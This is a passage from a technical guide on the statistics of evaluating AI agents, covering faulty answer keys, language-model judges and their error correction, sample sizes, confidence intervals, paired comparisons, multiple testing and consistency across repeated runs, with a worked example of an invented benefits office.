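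### Faulty answer keys

Most grading compares the outcome with an answer key, which is someone's statement of the correct result. Even widely used tests have many wrong keys or unfair grading rules.

| Test | What reviewers examined | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | All 50 original tasks | 24 (48%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 99 questions | 16 (16%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 138 tasks that a model often failed | 59% |
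| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 731 tasks, screened by software first | about 30% |

The physics figure comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depended on the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would have failed the question.

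The 59% for SWE-bench Verified is higher than the rate for the whole set, because OpenAI audited tasks that its model had often failed, which are more likely to be faulty. Even so, at least 16% of all 500 tasks were faulty. The most common fault was a test that required details the task didn't mention. In one case, the test required a function with a particular name, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

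Wrong answer keys distort measures of calibration as well as the pass rate, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, the agents' stated confidence matched their results much better.

Testers usually find faulty keys by reading failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this. A language model receives the record of a failed run, the written policy and the answer key, and decides whether the agent or the key was at fault. The key can be at fault because, for example, it is stricter than the policy or relies on database results the agent never received.

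Checking only the failures, however, biases the result upward, because every correction raises the score. It also misses answer keys and tests that accept wrong outcomes, so testers should read a random sample of the passes too. Automated reviewers seem worse at finding these errors. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, human reviewers identified tests that checked too little as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the automated review found such tests in 4.1%.

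The office in the example can have two experienced caseworkers independently decide each test application under the rules in force on the date of the application, with a third settling any disagreement. All three should decide before anyone sees the system's decisions. Some applications will remain ambiguous. The office can leave these out of the error rates, but it should report how many there were, because the same share of applications will be ambiguous in real use.

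### Programs, experts and language models as graders

A program with a correct answer key is the best grader for anything that can be checked in a database, such as whether the payment is right. It is cheap to run and normally gives the same verdict each time. When it errs, it is usually too strict. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write grading programs for four benchmarks, and the finished programs erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

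Zhang and colleagues also checked which official graders they could trust by testing them on attempts whose quality they already knew. These included a reference solution, an attempt that did nothing and an attempt that left out the last change to the database. A sound grader accepts the first, rejects the other two and gives the same verdicts each time it is run. The invented office could do the same with a correct approval, an untouched application and an approval without a payment.

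In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) rechecked 84 runs that a benchmark of professional tasks had recorded as passes. They tested whether the benchmark's own grader would reproduce the verdict, whether the agent had actually worked out its answer, whether its final report was true and whether the result held over five runs. Only 19 of the 84 passed all four checks. The checks cover more than grading errors, but some recorded passes scored zero when the researchers reran the grader on the saved output.

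Expert reviewers can judge things that no program can, such as whether a refusal letter explains the decision properly. They agree more often about results than about reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators review 18 physics solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. An organisation will therefore get more reliable labels by asking experts about outcomes than about reasoning.

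Language-model judges cost far less than expert readers, but their quality varies widely. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models on detecting errors in 237 physics solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. Guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 64% without the reference answer and 80% with it. Most of the improvement came from comparing final answers, as there was no evidence that the reference answer helped the models find faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

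The same experiment shows that a wrong answer key misleads language-model judges, not only programs. When the researchers told seven of the models that solutions with wrong answers were correct, the share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured two judges on mathematics and biology questions with an index that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. The results ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the judge, the subject and the model whose answers it graded. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With differences this large, a judge's published accuracy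 is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, so an organisation has to measure the judge's accuracy on its own outcomes.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

If an organisation knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the pass rate. In this calculation, sensitivity and specificity describe the grader, not the system under test. Sensitivity is the share of correct outcomes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect outcomes that it fails. The observed pass rate includes the correct outcomes it rightly passes and the incorrect ones it wrongly passes:

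observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator is the index that Fiedler used. When this index is close to zero, the grader is barely better than guessing and the correction becomes very unstable.

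Suppose that the invented office uses a language-model judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90, and observes a pass rate of 0.95. The true rate is then

(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.85 / 0.88 = 0.966.

In 1,000 outcomes, about 966 are correct and 34 are not. The judge wrongly fails 19 of the correct ones and wrongly passes 3 of the incorrect ones, so it passes 950 in total. It misjudges a larger share of the incorrect outcomes, but makes more mistakes on the correct ones because there are far more correct outcomes. This judge understates a system's true success rate when that rate is above about 83%, and overstates it when the rate is lower.

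This judge fails 2% of correct outcomes, so a perfect system would score only 98%. If the office required an observed pass rate of 99%, even a perfect system would usually fail.

The correction depends heavily on the estimated sensitivity. If the judge's sensitivity were really 0.96, the true rate would be 98.8%, and if it were 1, the true rate would be 94.4%. An error of 0.10 in the specificity would change the corrected rate by less than half a percentage point. Experts measuring a grader's error rates for an accurate system should therefore label mostly correct outcomes. For this judge, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would split 200 labels into about 179 correct outcomes and 21 incorrect ones.

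Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with a weaker judge, 1,000 machine grades and 200 human labels. The 95% confidence intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The formula assumes that the grader has the same error rates wherever it is used. Fiedler found that this assumption was badly wrong on biology questions, where one judge scored 0.09 on the index when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The invented office should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each system it compares. It should also measure them for each group of applicants, because a judge that misreads handwritten forms could make a fair system look biased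 against the people who use them.

### Combining human labels with machine grades

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many machine grades. The machine grades every outcome, experts label a random sample of the same outcomes, and the average disagreement in the sample corrects the overall result:

estimated rate = machine pass rate on all outcomes + (human pass rate − machine pass rate) on the labelled sample.

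Suppose the invented office's machine judge passes 95% of 2,000 outcomes. In a random sample of 200, it passes 188 (94%) and the experts pass 191 (95.5%). The judge's pass rate is 1.5 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 95% + 1.5 = 96.5%. The experts' labels alone would have given 95.5%. The judge's grades improve on this because its pass rate was lower in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sampled outcomes were slightly worse than the rest. A refined version of the method gives the judge's grades less weight when they correlate weakly with the experts' labels.

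The formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) give these approximate margins of error, at 95% confidence, for the judge in the earlier calculation.

| Method, with 200 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction, 2,000 machine grades | ±2.6 points |
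| Prediction-powered inference, 2,000 machine grades | ±1.8 points |

The sensitivity and specificity correction does no better here than ignoring the judge. It uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, whereas prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence about the system. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with real data. On a large collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of seven judges gave a more precise corrected estimate than the same number of human labels alone, though a judge did on an easier benchmark.

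Lee and colleagues still prefer the older correction because it remains valid when the labelled outcomes have a different true rate from the test, which might happen if an organisation reused last year's labels. Prediction-powered inference would then be biased. If the invented office draws fresh labels at random from each test, it avoids this problem, and prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

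A judge's grades may still need correcting even when they agree closely with experts' grades. Testers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. In one of Arawjo's simulations, comparisons using a judge with a kappa of 0.81, a level researchers usually call almost perfect, showed a difference between systems about 37% of the time when none existed, far above the accepted rate of 5%. A small systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can cause these false findings when it favours one of the systems.

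### How many human labels a judge needs

The answer depends on how closely the judge follows the experts. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that a combined design is worth:

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of outcomes and ρ² is the squared correlation between the machine grades and the human labels. The invented office's judge has a ρ² of about 0.54, so 200 human labels and 2,000 machine grades are worth about 390 human labels. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge if it is below 0.2.

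Kim instead starts from the precision an organisation wants and works out how many human labels it needs. If 200 human labels would be enough on their own and ρ² is 0.7, an organisation can use 100 labels with 400 machine grades, or 65 with 2,000. Each additional machine grade saves fewer labels, and the organisation would still need at least 60 however many machine grades it used.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 random human labels for each system or condition. That may be enough for the method to work, but it is too few for a highly accurate system. If 96.6% of outcomes are correct, 30 labels will include about one failure, which is almost no evidence of whether the judge can recognise failures.

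Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. Developers use some of these in the judge's instructions and some to refine it. They keep 40% to 45% for a single final test, because a judge will look more accurate than it is on the examples used to adjust it. Ideally, the final test contains 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. With 50 of each, the office would know its judge's sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points and its specificity to within about 8. This is enough to reject a poor judge but not to correct the results of a good one, because an error of 2 points in sensitivity can move the corrected rate from 96.6% to 98.8%.

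An organisation can also choose more carefully which outcomes the experts read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample grouped by the machine's scores, and adding more complicated corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the added complexity. In the invented office, the judge marks 100 of the 2,000 outcomes as failures. On average, about 61 of those are real failures and 39 are the judge's mistakes, while about 7 of the 1,900 passes are failures it missed. Experts could read all 100 outcomes marked as failures and a random 100 of the passes, and the office could then reweight the two groups by size. This would correct every false failure, the judge's most common error, so the office would only have to estimate how many failures the judge missed. It would also give the engineers about 61 real failures to study, compared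 with about 7 in a random sample of 200, although they would then need a new held-out set.

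## How many scenarios are needed to estimate a pass rate

Even with good scenarios and a sound grader, the measured pass rate can differ from the true rate by chance. The likely size of that difference depends mainly on the number of scenarios, so an organisation can work out how many it needs before testing. The calculations below cover the simplest case, in which the system runs once on each of *n* independent scenarios and the grader makes no mistakes.

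### The margin of error

Suppose that a correct outcome scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, and that the true rate is *p*. A randomly drawn scenario then scores 1 with probability *p*, even if some scenarios are much harder than others. The score's squared distance from *p* is (1 − p)² when the outcome is correct and p² when it is not, so its average squared distance, the variance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

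Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In a large test, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. That distance is the margin of error, *d*. Solving for *n* gives the planning formula

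n = z²p(1 − p)/d²,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The tester has to guess *p* in advance. If the invented benefits office expects a pass rate of 95% and wants to measure it to within 2 percentage points, it needs 457 scenarios. A margin of 1 point would take 1,825, because halving the margin requires four times as many. If the true rate were 90%, a margin of 2 points would take 865.

The required sample size hardly depends on how many cases the system will handle. A random sample of 457 applications is almost as informative about 4 million applications as about the office's 40,000. Whether the sampled cases are independent of each other matters much more. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that a model's score on 100 mathematics problems typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when each problem came from a different template, but by 9.2 points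 when all 100 came from ten templates.

The next table gives 95% confidence intervals, computed with Wilson's method, which the next part explains. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate.

| Scenarios | Observed 80% | Observed 95% | Observed 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.0–88.8% | 85.1–98.4% | 91.1–99.9% |
| 100 | 71.1–86.7% | 88.8–97.8% | 94.6–99.8% |
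| 300 | 75.1–84.1% | 91.9–96.9% | 97.1–99.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.4–82.4% | 93.5–96.2% | 98.2–99.5% |
| 3,000 | 78.5–81.4% | 94.2–95.7% | 98.6–99.3% |

(Since 95% and 99% of 50 are not whole numbers, those two entries apply the formula to the percentage itself.)

If the invented office's system decided 95 of 100 test applications correctly, its true pass rate could plausibly be from 88.8% to 97.8%. At 40,000 applications a year, that range corresponds to between about 860 and 4,470 wrong decisions.

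### Four ways to calculate the interval

The normal interval is the simplest. It is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed rate replacing the unknown *p* in the standard error formula. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve.

The normal-approximation interval works badly when a test has few failures. If a system passes every scenario, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which would mean the test had proved the system perfect. With only a few failures, the interval can extend above 100%. Its lower limit, which matters most, is also too high, because a system that was lucky in the test has both a high observed pass rate and a small estimated standard error.

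Wilson's interval, published in 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed one. It keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. If the observed rate is p̂, the ends of the interval are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution instead of the bell curve. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of passes. The interval includes every possible pass rate that an exact test would not reject. A 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

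The Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about how likely each possible true rate is before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then after *s* successes and *f* failures the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the interval. People often mistakenly interpret a confidence interval the same way.

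| Method | 95 of 100 correct | 99 of 100 correct | How often it contains a true rate of 95% (n = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.7–99.3% | 97.0–101.0% | 88% |
| Wilson | 88.8–97.8% | 94.6–99.8% | 97% |
| Exact | 88.7–98.4% | 94.6–100.0% | 98% |
| Bayesian | 88.8–97.8% | 94.6–99.8% | 97% |

The 88% in the last column is worse than it looks, because nearly all the misses are intervals that are too high. A system whose true rate is 95% gets at least 98 of 100 scenarios right about 12% of the time, and the normal interval then lies entirely above 95%. Someone who used the interval to approve systems would wrongly conclude that such a system's rate is above 95% almost five times as often as the intended 2.5%.

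### What simulations found on small test sets

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this problem with simulated tests whose true pass rates they knew. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. They then calculated several kinds of interval for every test and counted how often each kind contained the true rate.

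With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test's results to see how much the average moves, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated confidence at every test size. The 92.5% figure is an average over all true pass rates, and the normal interval does worse when the rate is high, as it is for most systems that an organisation would consider deploying.

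Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single pass rate. They decline to name a number of questions above which the normal interval becomes safe, because that number depends on the circumstances. The number of failures is a better guide to whether the normal interval is safe than the number of scenarios. With one failure in 1,000 scenarios, the normal interval still extends above 100%.

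Arawjo also recommends using Wilson's interval and avoiding the bootstrap for single pass rates, based on separate simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items. This matters in practice because the bootstrap is a common way to calculate confidence intervals, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the normal interval. Bowyer and colleagues wrote partly in response, but they accept that the normal interval works with thousands of questions. At 1,000 scenarios and an observed rate of 95%, the normal interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4%, and Wilson's runs from 93.5% to 96.2%.

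The rest of Miller's approach applies whichever interval a tester uses. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, reports a standard error beside every score, compares systems question by question and calculates in advance how many questions the test needs. Keller and colleagues found that the ordinary standard error gives valid intervals for accuracy on the larger set but overstates the uncertainty about accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

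### Showing that a system meets a requirement

Showing that a system's pass rate exceeds a threshold usually takes more scenarios than estimating the rate. Suppose the invented office requires a pass rate above 95% and a supplier offers a system whose true rate is 97%. About 280 scenarios would measure that rate to within 2 percentage points. But if a test of that size were strict enough to rarely accept systems that miss the requirement, it would accept this system less than half the time, even though it meets the requirement.

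The office therefore has to limit both the risk of accepting a system whose true pass rate is only 95% and the risk of rejecting one whose true rate is 97%. Suppose it allows a 5% chance of the first mistake and wants an 80% chance of accepting the 97% system. Statisticians call the 80% figure the power of the test.

The office then needs a pass mark, *c*, that satisfies both conditions. For a system at p₀ = 95% to reach the mark only 5% of the time, the mark must be 1.645 standard errors above 95%:

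c = p₀ + 1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

For a system at p₁ = 97% to reach it 80% of the time, it must be 0.842 standard errors below 97%:

c = p₁ − 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

Setting these equal and solving for *n* gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its engineering statistics handbook:

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

= [(0.3585 + 0.1436) / 0.02]² ≈ 630.

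The pass mark is about 96.4%, so the system passes if it fails no more than 22 of the 630 scenarios. Factories use the same kind of rule to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a sampling plan by its sample size and the largest acceptable number of defects.

The formula approximates binomial probabilities with a normal curve, so the office should check the plan using the exact probabilities. Here they are close to the targets. A system with a true pass rate of 95% would pass the test about 4.5% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 97% would pass about 80% of the time. NIST also gives a correction for the approximation, which adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) scenarios, or 50 in this case.

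The same rule can be expressed as a lower confidence bound, the lower end of a one-sided confidence interval. The system passes if this bound, calculated using Wilson's formula with z = 1.645, is above 95%. An observed rate of 95% or even 96% isn't enough, because a system that falls short of the requirement could easily score that well by luck.

The number of scenarios rises steeply as the true rate gets closer to the requirement.

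| True rate | Scenarios for an 80% chance of passing | Scenarios for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 120 | 150 |
| 98% | 250 | 320 |
| 97% | 630 | 830 |
| 96.5% | 1,170 | 1,570 |
| 96% | 2,740 | 3,720 |
| 95.5% | 11,360 | 15,580 |

(All rows assume a requirement of 95% and a 5% chance of accepting a system at exactly 95%. The figures are rounded, and the approximation is roughest for the smallest tests.)

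Halving the gap between a system's true accuracy and the required rate roughly quadruples the number of scenarios needed. The invented office's systems B and C are both 96.3% accurate, so either would need about 1,580 randomly drawn applications for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 95%. Overestimating the true rate makes the sample too small. If the office believed a supplier's figure of 99% and drew only 120 scenarios, a system that was actually 97% accurate would pass less than a third of the time, even though it meets the requirement.

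The office must fix the number of scenarios and the pass mark before testing starts. If it checked the results after every 50 scenarios and stopped as soon as they looked good enough, a poor system would have many chances to pass by luck, and the risk of wrongly accepting it would rise above 5%.

### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

An organisation often wants to know whether a new version of its system is better than the old one. If it tests each version on different scenarios, the standard error of the difference is

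√(SE_A² + SE_B²),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two pass rates. This is larger than either one alone, so small improvements are hard to detect.

Running both versions on the same scenarios usually greatly reduces the uncertainty in the comparison. Hard scenarios tend to be hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the tester compares results scenario by scenario. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra runs.

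Suppose the invented office runs an old and a new version of its system on the same 1,000 applications.

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 942 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 22 | 28 |

The old version is right 95.0% of the time and the new one 96.4%, a difference of 1.4 points. If the office ignored the pairing, its 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.4 to 3.2 points, so it couldn't rule out that the new version was worse. The standard error for paired results is

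√((b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²) / √n,

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of scenarios that only the old version and only the new version got right, here 8 and 22. The interval then runs from 0.3 to 2.5 points, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement.

McNemar's test, which leaves out the 970 applications on which the versions had the same result, leads to the same conclusion. If neither version were better, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to favour either one, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen about 1.6% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and testers conventionally call a result statistically significant, meaning hard to explain by chance alone, when its p-value is below 5%.

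The bell curve is also unreliable here when there are few disagreements. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that uses the exact coin-tossing calculation below 25 disagreements and an approximation above that. Arawjo recommends mid-p, a slightly less cautious version of the exact calculation, for tests of 15 to 100 items.

For a paired difference, Bonett and Price's adjusted normal interval seems a better default than a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two systems, though the choice makes little difference with 1,000 scenarios and 30 disagreements. Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal and bootstrap intervals were much too narrow on small tests and recommended the Bayesian method instead. In Arawjo's later simulations, Bonett and Price's interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, produced fewer false findings and ran much faster.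 The Bayesian method also got worse above about 125 items.

Pairing also reduces the number of scenarios a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × (share of scenarios on which the versions disagree − δ²) / δ².

For a difference of 1.4 percentage points and disagreement on 3% of scenarios, this gives about 1,190 scenarios, each run on both versions. If each version were tested on separate scenarios, the office would need about 3,290 per version.

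Miller uses a more general form of this formula, with an assumed variation between scores, to calculate that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions. Miller therefore advises that new tests contain at least 1,000. The assumed variation is plausible for two different models. Two versions of one system often disagree less, so detecting the same difference may take fewer questions, but an organisation may care about differences much smaller than 3 points, which take more questions to detect.

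### Testing several metrics, groups or candidates

Each additional test makes it more likely that at least one result will be misleading by chance. Testers may need to correct for this, depending on how they combine the results into a decision.

If a system must pass every requirement, the office doesn't need a stricter standard for each one, because a system that falls short on any metric has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that metric. But adding requirements makes good systems fail more often. A system with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 33% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the system would need about a 96% chance of passing each test. For a true rate of 97% and a requirement of 95%, this increases the number of scenarios per metric from 630 to about 1,060.

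The opposite problem arises when one pass among many tests is enough. Suppose the invented office tests ten suppliers' systems, each exactly 95% accurate, and buys any that passes. Each system has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The same is true if one supplier makes ten attempts, each on new scenarios, without improving its system.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With ten candidates, the office would allow each a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing instead of 5%, and would need about 1,240 scenarios per candidate instead of 630. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 5%/m, the next smallest with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

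Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine older language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas could not pair the results because only total scores were public, and a paired analysis might have found more of the gaps significant.

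A search for groups that the system treats badly needs a different balance between false alarms and missed harm. If the office checks 20 groups of applicants without any correction, it should expect about one false alarm, which it would then have to investigate. A strict correction would prevent most false alarms but make real harm easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false, is a reasonable compromise. The office should then use new scenarios to retest any group it identifies.

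The sample sizes in this section apply separately to each group for which the office sets a requirement. A random sample of 630 eligible applications would include only about 63 from self-employed people. If the system decided 60 of those correctly, the interval would run from 86.9% to 98.4%.

### Whether 100 examples are enough

Much of the common advice to use 100 examples is for tasks other than showing that a system meets a requirement. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with 100 records to discover how a system fails. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for testing whether a language-model judge can replace human annotators, because judges that pass with 300 items usually pass with about 100. Comparing judges with one another takes more items.

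A set of 100 random scenarios works well for discovering faults. It has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 3% of cases, and a 63% chance for a fault that affects 1%. It can also expose a bad system, since a system that gets only 80 of 100 right almost certainly has a true pass rate below 95%. In a factory example from NIST's handbook, the test needs only 102 items because the manager wants to detect a doubling of the defect rate from 10% to 20%.

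However, 100 scenarios can rarely show that a good system is good enough. If the invented office wanted less than a 5% chance of accepting a system with a true pass rate of 95%, it could allow at most one failure in 100. It would then accept a system with a true rate of 97% only 19% of the time. If the office instead accepted any system that got at least 95 of 100 right, it would accept a system with a true rate of 95% 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% 18% of the time.

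Miller's 1,000 questions are enough to distinguish 97% from 95%, but not 96% from 95%. Neither 1,000 nor 630 suits every test, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to use a power analysis, like the one that gave 630, and to weigh the result against the cost. The healthcare primer likewise recommends calculating a comparison's sample size in advance, based on the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

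## Measuring consistency across repeated runs and reworded cases

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that the system runs once on each scenario. To measure consistency, a tester has to run scenarios several times. The tester also has to reword some of them, because a system can answer one wording consistently and still answer another differently.

### The chance that one run, or every run, succeeds

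Two metrics summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a scenario succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run of a scenario succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for that scenario

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

The figure for a whole test is the average over its scenarios. When *k* is 1, both metrics equal the pass rate.

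The tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both metrics from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. Putting the observed rate c/n into the formulas gives biased answers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, set out the standard unbiased estimators:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The tester needs at least *k* runs of each scenario.

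If a scenario succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, four of the ten ways to choose three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10 = 0.40. Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 gives 0.51. Cubing gives estimates that are too high on average because it raises the estimate more after lucky results than it lowers it after unlucky ones. If the true *p* were 0.5, for example, the true pass^3 would be 0.125. Over many sets of five runs, cubing the observed rate would give an average of 0.20, while counting the choices that contain only successes would give 0.125. For pass@k, the simple formula gives estimates that are too low on average.

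The unbiased estimate for a single scenario is still very rough. With five runs, the estimate of pass^3 can only be 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 1. It becomes useful when the tester averages it over many scenarios.

### Why the pass rate does not determine consistency

Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time on every scenario. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. A second system always succeeds on 90% of the scenarios and never on the rest, so its pass^8 is 0.90. Both have a pass rate of 90%.

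For any system, pass^k lies between the pass rate raised to the power *k* and the pass rate itself. It equals the lower value when all scenarios are equally difficult, and the higher value when the system either always or never succeeds on each one. Calculating pass^k from a published pass rate therefore requires knowing how the failures are spread across scenarios.

Real systems fall between the extremes, as three experiments show.

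| Test | Model | k | Pass rate | pass^k | pass^k if all scenarios were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Coding | Devstral-2 | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
| Business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.1% |
| Satellite images | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 70.0% |
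| Satellite images | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 81.0% | 77.0% | 53.1% |
| Satellite images | DeepSeek Flash | 3 | 80.7% | 68.1% | 52.6% |

In every row, pass^k is far above the figure in the last column, so each model's failures are concentrated in some scenarios. Pass^k values are comparable only between rows with the same test and the same *k*.

### What the experiments did

The coding results come from Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran three openly available models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model with two sets of agent software and at two temperature settings, zero and the one the model's developer recommended. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for 60,000 runs in total.

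Within each combination, the best of the ten whole-test scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. A developer who tests an old and a new version once each could therefore easily mistake luck for an improvement of 2 or 3 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of the whole test per agent, and detecting one of 1 point takes 36. These figures account for variation between runs on the same 500 problems, but not for variation due to the choice of problems.

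The researchers also checked where two runs of the same problem first differed. For one of the models, they typically differed by the fifth token at the recommended temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero. In one case at temperature zero, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

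Repeated attempts can make a system look much better or much worse than its pass rate suggests. With one set of software, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run, but 52.9% at least once in five runs. Across the 12 combinations, the largest gain from one attempt to five was 24.9 percentage points.

Li and colleagues ran each of the 507 business tasks 20 times in Thinkingbox, the test environment that compares the final database with the correct one. Claude Opus 5 had a pass rate only 9 percentage points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it completed 48% of the tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 18% for Kimi-K3. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, who always opens with the same request but can word later replies differently. Including that variation makes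 sense because an organisation's real customers will vary too, but it means the results don't measure the models' randomness alone.

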